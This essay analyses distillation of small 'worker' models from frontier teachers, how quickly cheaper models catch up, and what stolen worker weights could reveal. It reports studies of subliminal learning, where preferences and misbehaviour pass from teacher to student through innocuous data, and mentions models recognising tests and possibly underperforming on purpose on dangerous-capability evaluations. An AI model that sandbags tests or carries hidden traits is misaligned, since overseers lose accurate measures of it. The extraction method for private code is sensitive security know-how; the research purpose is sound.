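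Other experiments also found that small students did no better with a larger teacher. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned about as much from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from a 14-billion-parameter one. *SOD* (2026), which trained small models to use tools, found that standard on-policy distillation gave a 0.6-billion-parameter student worse average results with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one.

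The capacity gap does not guarantee a long worker lag, even though it can make a developer's strongest model a poor teacher for a small worker. The measured penalties are modest. Bao's smallest student lost 1.8 percentage points when its teacher went from 6 times its size to 14 times, and 3.1 points when the teacher reached 28 times. The developer can also avoid much of the problem by distilling from a medium-sized model, by training the student for longer, which changes which teacher suits it best, or by going through an intermediate model, an older technique that *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes. *SOD*'s method gives less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance seems unreliable, and with that change the larger teacher produced the better student at both sizes tested.

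It is also unclear how much the gap matters in practice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists when students learn from written reasoning, but argues that earlier studies did not examine its effect under realistic conditions. A worker would also be far larger than most of the students in these experiments, and Bao's larger students learned well from larger teachers.

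### The students of DeepSeek and Alibaba

The best-known example of distilled reasoning dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, along with smaller student models trained on R1's written reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1 performs about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning and mathematics. Two of the students, one with 32 billion parameters built on Qwen and one with 70 billion built on Meta's Llama, beat OpenAI's o1-mini at programming and mathematics. DeepSeek also found that a small model learned more from R1 than from the same reinforcement learning.

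Both DeepSeek students did this even though they were built on other companies' models and learned only from text, without token-by-token scoring. An in-house worker would have a better starting point today, so a developer could probably keep more of the teacher's capability than the R1 students did.

Problem difficulty may explain why DeepSeek's students did better with a large teacher than with reinforcement learning alone, while the two methods came out nearly equal in Bao's experiments. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds, and even Bao's smallest models could solve a fair share of their problems. When a small model almost never succeeds, reinforcement learning gives it little to learn from, but a stronger teacher can still show it a solution. A developer's research problems are probably closer to this case.

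Alibaba made distillation a routine part of producing its models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six students with between 0.6 billion and 30 billion parameters. Their teachers were the two largest Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 235 billion. In the first phase, the students learned basic skills by training on the teachers' written answers, both with and without reasoning. In the second, the students wrote their own answers, and Alibaba adjusted their weights to bring their token probabilities closer to a teacher's. Alibaba used the same two phases for its models that handle images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

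One result from Qwen3 suggests that students gain new abilities. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation raised the share of mathematics problems that a student solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point left that share unchanged. If the student had only become better at picking out answers it could already produce, the share should have stayed about the same.

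Tang and Yang also cite researchers who disagree. In some studies, the student model before distillation matched or overtook the distilled version when both had many attempts. Another study got similar gains without a teacher, by discouraging the student from writing tokens that it considered unlikely. Some of what looks like transferred ability may therefore be ability that the student already had. This matters little to a thief, who gets the worker's skills wherever they came from, but more to a developer who hopes to limit a worker by limiting what its teacher shows it.

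### Skills and facts

Tang and Yang tried to separate skill from knowledge. They invented 25 "facts", each a random table that turns a pair of digits into another digit, so a model can't work out an entry it hasn't memorised. The students learned 20 of the tables and practised chaining them, using each step's result in the next. One teacher then learned the other five tables. Another learned to solve branching problems, where a model must work out separate parts and combine them later. The researchers repeated the experiment with four base models, with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters.

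The skill transferred well. After on-policy distillation, students solved an average of 79 percent of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with under 1 percent for students whose teacher lacked the skill. Knowledge of the new tables mostly did not transfer. Students correctly answered 13 percent of single questions about them and 0.5 percent of chains that used a new table at every step.

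The results were similar with real questions, although the gain in skill was much smaller. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, which it answered with 85 percent accuracy. Its student, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, started at 11 percent and ended at 10, even though it was distilled on those same questions. With a teacher trained in competition mathematics, the student went from 17 to 24 percent on new problems. The teacher scored 44 percent, so the student closed only about a quarter of the initial gap.

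The facts failed to transfer because of the quantity that training minimized. Suppose the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 90 percent and a student that hasn't learned the answer gives it 0.1 percent. On-policy distillation usually minimizes Σ q log(q / p), where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Canberra contributes 0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.9) to that sum, or about −0.007, so missing the answer has almost no effect on it. The opposite measure, Σ p log(p / q), weights each error by the teacher's probability. Canberra then contributes 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.001), or about 6.1, so training strongly favors correcting the omission.

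When Tang and Yang switched to the second measure, accuracy on single questions about the new tables rose from 11 to 54 percent for the Qwen model and from 33 to 94 percent for a Google Gemma model. A method that combines the two measures reached 64 percent on the facts and 86 percent on the branching problems with the Qwen model. A developer can therefore choose a method that teaches its worker facts.

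Rarely stated facts are harder to pass on by any of these methods, because a fact has to come up during distillation for the student to learn it directly. A teacher may have learned hundreds of details about one old piece of software but output only three of them during distillation. A developer can partly make up for this by giving the worker documents to consult, and a thief can do the same if the missing facts are public.

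### Long tasks and unfamiliar problems

Research often takes hundreds of steps, so small differences in reliability add up. If neither model can recover from errors, a teacher that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a student that gets 98 percent right finishes it 13 percent of the time. The two would look almost equal on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller, but a student may still lag further behind its teacher on long projects than on ordinary benchmarks.

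*CoT-Proxy* (2026) studies small student models that reason well on single questions but do poorly on long tasks, where a model has to act, look at the result and act again. It reports that these students can learn how a teacher works through long tasks from the teacher's actions, without seeing its reasoning. It cites earlier work that attributes failures on long tasks to poor execution of the steps, which would explain why the actions are enough.

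If that holds for larger models, small models lag on long tasks partly because of how developers have trained them, and developers could reduce that lag. The finding would also weaken one advantage developers have over outsiders, because paying users can often see much of what an AI agent does, even when its developer hides the reasoning.

The evidence on unfamiliar problems is encouraging for developers but narrow. Tang and Yang's students were 79 percent accurate on new branching structures, compared with 81 percent on structures their teacher had trained on. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, the skill carried over to another language and to longer problems. But every new problem in these tests closely resembled the training problems. A worker would sometimes face unsolved problems in code unlike any public benchmark. GLM-5.2's weak result on the unpublished PortBench test is a reason for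 caution, though no one has shown that distillation caused it.

A distilled worker should therefore be best at well-defined programming and mathematics, especially where many tasks share a structure, and worst at recalling obscure facts, unless its developer has trained it specifically to know them. Its ability on long projects probably falls between the two. Taste in choosing experiments is harder to predict, because none of these studies measured it. Taste is hard to teach with reinforcement learning, since the value of an experiment may not be clear for months. On-policy distillation needs only the teacher's probabilities, not the experiment's outcome, so it could in principle pass on whatever taste the teacher has.

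## How quickly smaller models catch up with the strongest

A small model can match what the strongest model could do a few months ago and still be well behind today's strongest model. Claims that small models catch up quickly usually compare them with the earlier model, while claims that they stay behind usually compare them with the current one. The value of a stolen worker model depends on how it compares with both.

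### The standing gap

Suppose the strongest model's score rises steadily by r points a year, and a worker reaches each level L months after the strongest model did. L is then the worker lag. Today's worker has the score that the strongest model had L months ago, and the strongest model has gained more points since then:

standing gap = r × L / 12

If r and L stay constant, so does the gap. Workers soon match each level the strongest model reaches, but by then the strongest model has improved, so they never catch up with it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on its index rises by 14 points a year.

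| Worker lag | Standing gap |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 7 points |

For comparison, Lee reports Epoch scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship from July (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

The gap also grows when progress speeds up. If automated research doubled the yearly gain to 28 points and the lag stayed at three months, the gap would grow from 3.5 points to 7. The developer's worker models would catch up as quickly as before, but a thief who stole one would be further behind the best model.

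### Pairs of models from one developer

The closest public evidence on the worker lag comes from the cheaper models that developers sell alongside their strongest ones. This evidence is seriously limited because a low price doesn't prove that a model is small or that it learned from a larger one. The price also depends on the hardware, the developer's profit margin and competition. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can infer little about either model's size from that difference.

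OpenAI calls its current Sol model "efficient" and "versatile", but those words don't establish that Sol is smaller than Astra or distilled from it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the sizes of the models compared here. Unless a developer says more, these pairs show only that cheaper models catch up, not why they do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Later that month it released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of those prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the cheaper model "nearly matches" Astra at coding, computer use and professional work.

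Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the two models tied on DeepSWE, a programming test. Sol scored 2.1 percentage points below Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and cost about a seventh as much per task. Astra kept its lead on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done by typing commands, but Sol more than doubled its predecessor's score and cost $5.47 per task, compared with $23.80 for Astra.

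On programming, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol took less than a month to reach the level of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model. But OpenAI had by then built a better model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was stronger on complex tasks. It decided not to release that model because it was worse at staying within the limits that users set. Public scores don't measure how far GPT-6.1 Sol trailed GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the comparison that matters if a worker's teacher is also unreleased.

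OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together on 17 November 2026. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Sol costs $2 and $10. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives their scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At their highest reasoning settings, Astra scored 62 and Sol scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. An average task cost $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 with Sol.

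Sol came out on the same day as the new Astra but only matched the old one, which was two and a half months old. Its lag on this index was therefore at most about two and a half months, since an earlier Sol might have reached that level sooner. Sol scored 5 points below the new Astra. This index and Epoch's use different scales, so the lags in months are easier to compare than the gaps in points.

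On GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, the gap between its stronger model, Astra, and its cheaper one, Sol, widened by 0.9 percentage points even though both improved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the cheaper Claude Opus 5 about six weeks later, in July. In the comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on most of the tests, including Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work (55.5 percent against 48.7). Opus 5 also led by 63.1 to 62.1 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, but it had little reason to favor one Claude model over another.

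In September, Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7 on the same version of the index, 2.6 points more than Opus 5. Opus 5, the cheaper model, had overtaken the June flagship but was behind the new one within six weeks.

**GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.** OpenAI's flagship in July 2026 was Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two cheaper models released with it, Terra and Luna, of which Luna was the fastest and most cost-efficient. The Decoder reports that Terra and Luna both scored higher than GPT-5.5, the flagship from that spring, on an internal OpenAI index of AI research. Sol scored highest, 16.2 points above GPT-5.5. The tasks included debugging research systems, improving training recipes, running machine learning experiments and making another model better.

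On OpenAI's own index, its cheapest July model was therefore better at AI research than its best public model from a few months earlier. It trailed the new flagship by less than 16.2 points. Of the tests compared here, this index is the closest to a worker model's job.

Luna may also be the closest of these models to a worker. According to The Decoder's headline, Luna is smaller than Sol, and Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the stage after general pretraining, largely by itself. That doesn't establish that Luna was distilled from Sol, because a model can set up and run another model's training without supplying the answers it learns from.

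| Older flagship | Later, cheaper model | Time between them | How the cheaper model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, July | At most 3.5 months | Ahead on OpenAI's AI research index |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Claude Opus 5, July | About 1.5 months | Ahead on most tests, well behind on the hardest mathematics |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.1 Sol, September | Under 1 month | Level on programming, behind on scientific work |
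| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Sol, November | 2.5 months | About level on a general index |

### Where the cheaper models stay behind

Cheaper models seem to take longer to catch up on the hardest work. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on most tests, but on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 it scored 73.2 percent against 87.8, failing more than twice as many. It also did worse on ExploitGym, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, scoring 22.0 percent against 28.4.

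A gap also remains in AI research ability. OpenAI rates each model's dangerous capabilities against two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. In the other two fields, both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

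In research, which is what the developer wants a worker for, GPT-6.2 Astra is above the threshold and the cheaper model, Sol, is below it. This is the best evidence in these pairs for premise 1, the claim that a worker is well below the strongest model. But it doesn't show how far below the threshold Sol is, and a later Sol might pass it within months. Astra was the first model OpenAI released that was above the threshold, so there is no earlier case for estimating how long a cheaper model takes to catch up.

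This may be partly because research and difficult mathematics both take many steps, and small differences in reliability add up over those steps. A developer's worker model could therefore write code about as well as the strongest model but finish far fewer research projects on its own.

### Consumer hardware, density and efficiency

The pairs cover two companies over a few months. Longer-term studies cover many more models, though none of them measures the worker lag directly.

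In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* that the best models' performance becomes available on a single gaming graphics card after roughly 6 to 12 months. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each. The practical limit is lower because a running model also needs memory for other things.

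The lag of 6 to 12 months is for models that are small and open-weight, both of which lengthen it. A worker would be distilled from its developer's best model and run on data-center chips, so it could be better trained and larger, and its lag would probably be shorter.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size more directly in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They estimated how many parameters a standard reference model would need to match a given model's test scores, and divided that number by the model's actual number of parameters:

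density = parameters the reference model would need / actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every three and a half months. If that continues, the time until a model k times smaller can match a given score is

L = 3.5 × log₂ k months

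A model half the size of the strongest would take 3.5 months to catch up with it, one a fifth of the size about 8 months, and one a tenth of the size nearly 12 months.

These lags are much longer than the two and a half months GPT-6.2 Sol took to match GPT-6 Astra. There are at least two possible explanations. Sol may not be much smaller than Astra, even though it costs a fifth as much per token as Astra did. Under the formula, a lag of two and a half months corresponds to a model about 60 percent of the size. Or Sol may be much smaller, and OpenAI's methods, perhaps including distillation from a stronger model, may have let it catch up faster than the open-weight trend.

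A worker a tenth the size of its teacher might trail it by close to a year if the first explanation is right, in which case a thief could download something better, but by only a few months if the second is right. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the two sizes. The law is also a rough guide, since it tracks the densest open-weight models on public benchmarks, and a new flagship may be less dense than those and so easier to match.

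As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenth of the computing power would be enough after about 27 months.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work implied that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor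 grows with computing power, so they conclude that small models have benefited far less from better algorithms than people had assumed.

These efficiency estimates, even if right, are for models trained from scratch. A distilled worker learns from a teacher that its developer has already paid to train, so it may not lag the strongest models by the years the estimates suggest. The estimates are a better guide to how soon a rival could build an equivalent model without stealing anything.

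### How far to trust the scores

Benchmarks may make cheaper models look closer to the best than they are, and OpenAI's figures support this. In the launch table for GPT-6 Astra, Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tied on the Artificial Analysis index, at 61.2 and 60.9. Yet Astra scored 64.6 percent on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 22.4 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from software flaws found in the previous three months, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and Sol scored 5.5 percent.

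Epoch's index separated these two models by only 4 points, close to the standing gap for a worker model that lags by three months. A small gap on the index can therefore coincide with a nearly threefold difference on a difficult scientific test and a sevenfold difference at attacking unfamiliar software.

Easy tests are one reason for this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6, so no model could have scored much higher than either. Another reason is averaging, which can offset a lead in one area with a deficit in another. Lee shows that Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but 3 points behind it on software engineering.

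Developers also choose which comparisons to advertise. OpenAI said when it announced GPT-6.2 Sol that the model came within 0.5 points of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test by the company Cognition, but the two models are 5 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

Some test results might be wrong because the models recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and Mowshowitz worries that models may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills. If stronger models deliberately do badly more often, such tests would understate the gap between them and smaller models.

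There are also reasons to think the near-parity is partly real. Tuning for public tests seems to inflate open-weight models' scores, but it should matter less here because two models from one company have probably had similar tuning. OpenAI also says many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol by default for technical and non-technical work, though they presumably have access to Astra too. Speed and usage limits may explain some of that preference, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting it, but its staff would be unlikely to choose a model that regularly failed at their work.

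The skeptic's point is therefore stronger for hard and unfamiliar problems than for the routine programming that would take up much of a worker model's time.

### A range for the worker lag

A reasonable estimate of the worker lag is one to six months, most likely about three for general ability. The pairs mostly suggest a lag of one to two and a half months. The estimate is higher because the pairs measure lag from released models, and a worker's teacher might have been used in-house for weeks or months before release. Epoch's figure of 6 to 12 months is for models that run on a gaming card, which suggests it is an upper limit for a worker that is larger and better trained.

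The estimate is most certain for programming, where the cheaper models have repeatedly matched a recent flagship within three months. It is much less certain for independent research. Luna's result suggests a lag of a few months at most, but GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the High threshold, so the lag could be longer. The estimate is also uncertain for a very small worker, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't revealed how small their cheaper models are. If the density trend applies, the lag for a worker a tenth of its teacher's size could fall well outside the estimated range.

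Most current measurements put open-weight models four to eight months behind the strongest models, so a worker with a three-month lag would still be ahead of the best open-weight model.

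## What a student reveals about its teacher and its developer

A worker no better than a free model could still be worth stealing if it contained knowledge that only its developer has. The months-of-lead rule compares general ability, so it doesn't count such knowledge. Premise 2 of the argument for protecting workers less is that workers lack this knowledge.

That premise covers rare facts and skills, traits that pass unnoticed from teacher to student, the developer's own methods and code, and anything that would help someone attack the teacher. A worker's weights probably contain many of the teacher's rare skills and some of any private material the developer trained the worker on. They reveal much less about how the developer built the teacher, and no known method can recover the teacher's weights from them.

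### Rare skills and facts

Students pick up skills more reliably than facts, so a worker is more likely to keep a rare ability, such as building browser attacks, than a detail its teacher seldom mentions. A thief can use a skill just by running the model, without having to extract it from the weights.

Not every skill a student learns from its teacher is distinctive, though. The AI company CTGT trained one copy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It gave a second copy hints about its mistakes and trained it on its own corrected answers. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that the self-taught copy did as well as the one taught by DeepSeek every time CTGT repeated the training. The teacher apparently supplied nothing the student couldn't have learned without it.

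A thief gains most from skills that are harder to reproduce, perhaps because the developer used a lot of computing power or private problems to train them. Long research tasks and advanced cyberattacks are plausible examples.

### Subliminal learning

A developer can remove sensitive content from the text it uses for distillation, but a student may still learn things from that text that no reader would find there. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a preference for owls to a student through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

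Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the set-up and repeat it with open-weight models. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked this student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf 8.9 percent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher told that it loved wolves, it named the wolf up to 50.4 percent of the time with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in both training and testing. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both, the figure reached 97.9 percent.

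The usual explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ, while the student still has the starting weights. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ, where g measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. (The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results.) Training the student on the teacher's output moves its weights by a small positive multiple of (g · Δ) g. Multiplying that step by Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

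(g · Δ) × (g · Δ) = (g · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the prompt is about numbers and Δ came from training about wolves. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because they then have no common Δ.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. When they undid that shift in a trained student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The directions seem to be specific to each model. In tests of ten traits, steering the model OLMo in its own direction for a trait, such as loving wolves, made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

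### Whether it would affect a worker

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the preference transferred with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) but not when they trained all the weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The preference also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The student that named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time did so only 12.9 percent of the time without a system prompt.

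Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with smaller models. They found transfer even when they trained all the weights, and even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though transfer between different models was much weaker. The table shows their results for students trained on number lists. A control is a student trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

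| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

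A worker smaller than its teacher has fewer weights, so it can't start from the same ones unless it was made by pruning the teacher. The number-list results therefore suggest that little would pass unnoticed from a teacher to a typical worker.

On-policy distillation, which a developer would probably use, is a greater concern. Tang and colleagues used it to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But the method gives the student the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position, even in text unrelated to animals. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals, in 43 variant spellings, from the training signal. The smallest model in the comparison, with 160 million parameters, also acquired little from larger teachers, and transfer from larger to smaller models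 is what matters for a worker.

Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, and results vary greatly even among those. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that a preference for whales transferred almost perfectly through summaries of text, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. None of these experiments passed on anything as detailed and exact as a training recipe through unrelated text. Harmful habits are a more realistic worry. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) made two teachers misbehave and distilled students from them using only harmless data, and some of the misbehavior still reached the students.

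### CTGT's censored teacher

CTGT's experiment, published in July 2026, tested a more realistic trait. DeepSeek's V4 Flash refuses or softens its answers on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Yu and colleagues wrote 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a China-related subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different American laboratories then graded the answers for censorship on a scale from 0 to 100.

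On the 76 pairs about politics, V4 Flash scored 45.45 points higher for censorship on the Chinese subjects than on their matched counterparts. The gap was 0.43 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and −1.39 points for the copy that had learned finance from V4 Flash. Learning from a heavily censored teacher did not make the student measurably more censored.

This is good evidence about that pair of models but weak evidence about workers. The teacher and student came from different companies, and the training text contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. In *Show HN*, a forum discussion of the study, CTGT's founder (posting as cgorlla) said that earlier research predicts no transfer in such a case. He plans to try a Chinese teacher model with a Chinese student model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT didn't test questions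 that trigger general safety rules.

The training set was also small. A passage quoted in the forum discussion lists 176 on-policy examples, while Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists of numbers. The small size may matter less, since Tang and colleagues got about 90 percent of the usual on-policy transfer from a few hundred texts used repeatedly. A worker model would still learn from far more of its teacher's output, on many more subjects.

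### What a thief can read from the weights

Some of a student's traits can identify its teacher. The forum post *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a model trained on Claude's answers called itself Claude in about 53 percent of samples, compared with 2.8 percent after training on human answers. Training on answers from GPT-5.5 and two other models had little such effect. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that identifying a teacher is very hard from the student alone, but feasible when the student can be compared with an earlier version of itself.

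Someone who steals a worker already knows who made it, but could learn more by comparing two versions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits a student has picked up from the changes in its weights, without seeing the training data. It also cites a method that trains a separate model to describe what knowledge fine-tuning added, based on such changes.

These methods need the weights from before the change. If a developer built its workers on an open-weight model, a thief could download the earlier version. If the developer trained them from scratch, the thief would have to steal an earlier version too, perhaps from the same storage system.

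### The developer's methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), divides a developer's algorithmic insights into those used before and during a model's main training, such as a new architecture; those used afterwards, such as a better form of reinforcement learning; and those that make the finished model run better, such as a cheaper way of serving answers.

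Insights leak more easily than weights, mainly because they can be small. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a few lines of code describing a training technique might take two kilobytes. A limit on how fast data can leave a building may stop someone from copying the weights, but it won't stop a short message. RAND lists 44 ways of obtaining insights, including casual conversation and a glimpse of someone's screen. Many staff need to know a technique to apply it, and any of them could leak it.

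Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, though they don't say which. Architecture is the clearest case. A weights file consists of tables of numbers, and a thief who stole a worker could use the number and shapes of those tables to work out how many layers the model has, how wide they are and, often, how they connect, though some details might be missing.

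However, a worker may not share its teacher's architecture. DeepSeek built its R1 students on Qwen and Llama models, so their weights reveal Alibaba's and Meta's designs but not R1's. A worker that the developer designed itself would probably resemble its teacher more closely, because using one design for both saves engineering work. A thief would then learn the general design, but not necessarily the teacher's size or any parts the developer left out of the worker.

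The training recipe is harder to recover. It includes the order of the training data, the rules for filtering it, the settings at each stage and the way the developer rewarded good answers. Many different recipes could lead to similar weights, so a thief might see that a worker is unusually good at long tasks but not be able to tell why. Methods for serving a model cheaply are mostly in the software that runs it, so copying the weights alone would not reveal them.

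A leaked insight could be worth more than the worker. Stolen weights are useful immediately, but the thief's lead disappears as open-weight models improve. A rival that steals a new training method can apply it to every later model, and keeps its advantage until others discover the method too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made chatbots much more usable. Someone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run but could have improved every language model they trained. A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from an insight, so insights matter most to rival laboratories and the states behind them.

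RAND treats adequate protection of the weights as a starting point for protecting insights. But the experts it consulted considered spying through people highly feasible for attackers at every level. A state that wanted one training technique might find it easier to recruit an engineer than to steal a worker model and search its weights.

### Memorised code

A worker trained on the developer's private code could reveal some of that code, because language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. Researchers recovered names, phone numbers and pieces of code from OpenAI's GPT-2 by generating large amounts of text and looking for passages that the model predicted unusually well. Models memorise a passage more readily if it appears many times in the training data, and larger models generally memorise more.

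Suppose a developer fine-tunes a worker on its whole codebase so that it knows the company's internal tools. A thief could prompt the worker with the opening lines of a typical training program and see how it continues. He could then compare the probabilities that the worker and an open-weight coding model assign to each passage. A passage to which both models assign high probability is probably common public code, while one to which only the worker does is more likely to be private. The thief has the exact probabilities, and nobody can block his attempts.

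The thief would probably recover fragments of the codebase rather than all of it. He is much more likely to recover a setup file that engineers had copied into 500 projects than a program that appeared once. Some of the output would also be invented. He can test an ordinary function by running it, but he may not discover that a setting for a large training run is wrong until he has paid for the run.

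Exact copies of code may matter less than general know-how. A worker trained on thousands of the company's training programs would tend to use the company's techniques when asked to write a new one. A rival could ask for such a program and study the choices that differ from public practice. The most valuable techniques may be especially exposed, because a short technique that improves every model is likely to appear throughout the codebase.

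If the worker learns only from its teacher, less of this material should get through. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination* (2026) studies teachers that have trained on the answers to a test and students that have not. Across eight classification tests, the teacher gained a lot from having seen the answers, but the student usually gained little or nothing. Writing code is a different task, but the result fits the finding that facts transfer poorly when they don't come up during distillation.

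In the worker-model arrangement, though, they would come up, because the teacher's outputs include repairs to the developer's training code and designs for its experiments. A student trained on those outputs is therefore trained on private code. Unless the developer can filter that material out, premise 2 is doubtful for the worker the developer most needs, one already trained in how the company builds models. How much a thief could recover is uncertain, because no developer has published such a test on a model trained on its own research code.

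### Attacking the teacher

A student's weights do not contain its teacher's weights. Distillation makes the student's outputs resemble the teacher's, and many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs. For example, swapping two of a model's internal units, along with all their connections, changes the weights file but none of the model's answers. A smaller student also has too few weights to specify its teacher's exactly. A thief could train a larger model on the student's outputs, but this would produce a new model rather than recover the teacher.

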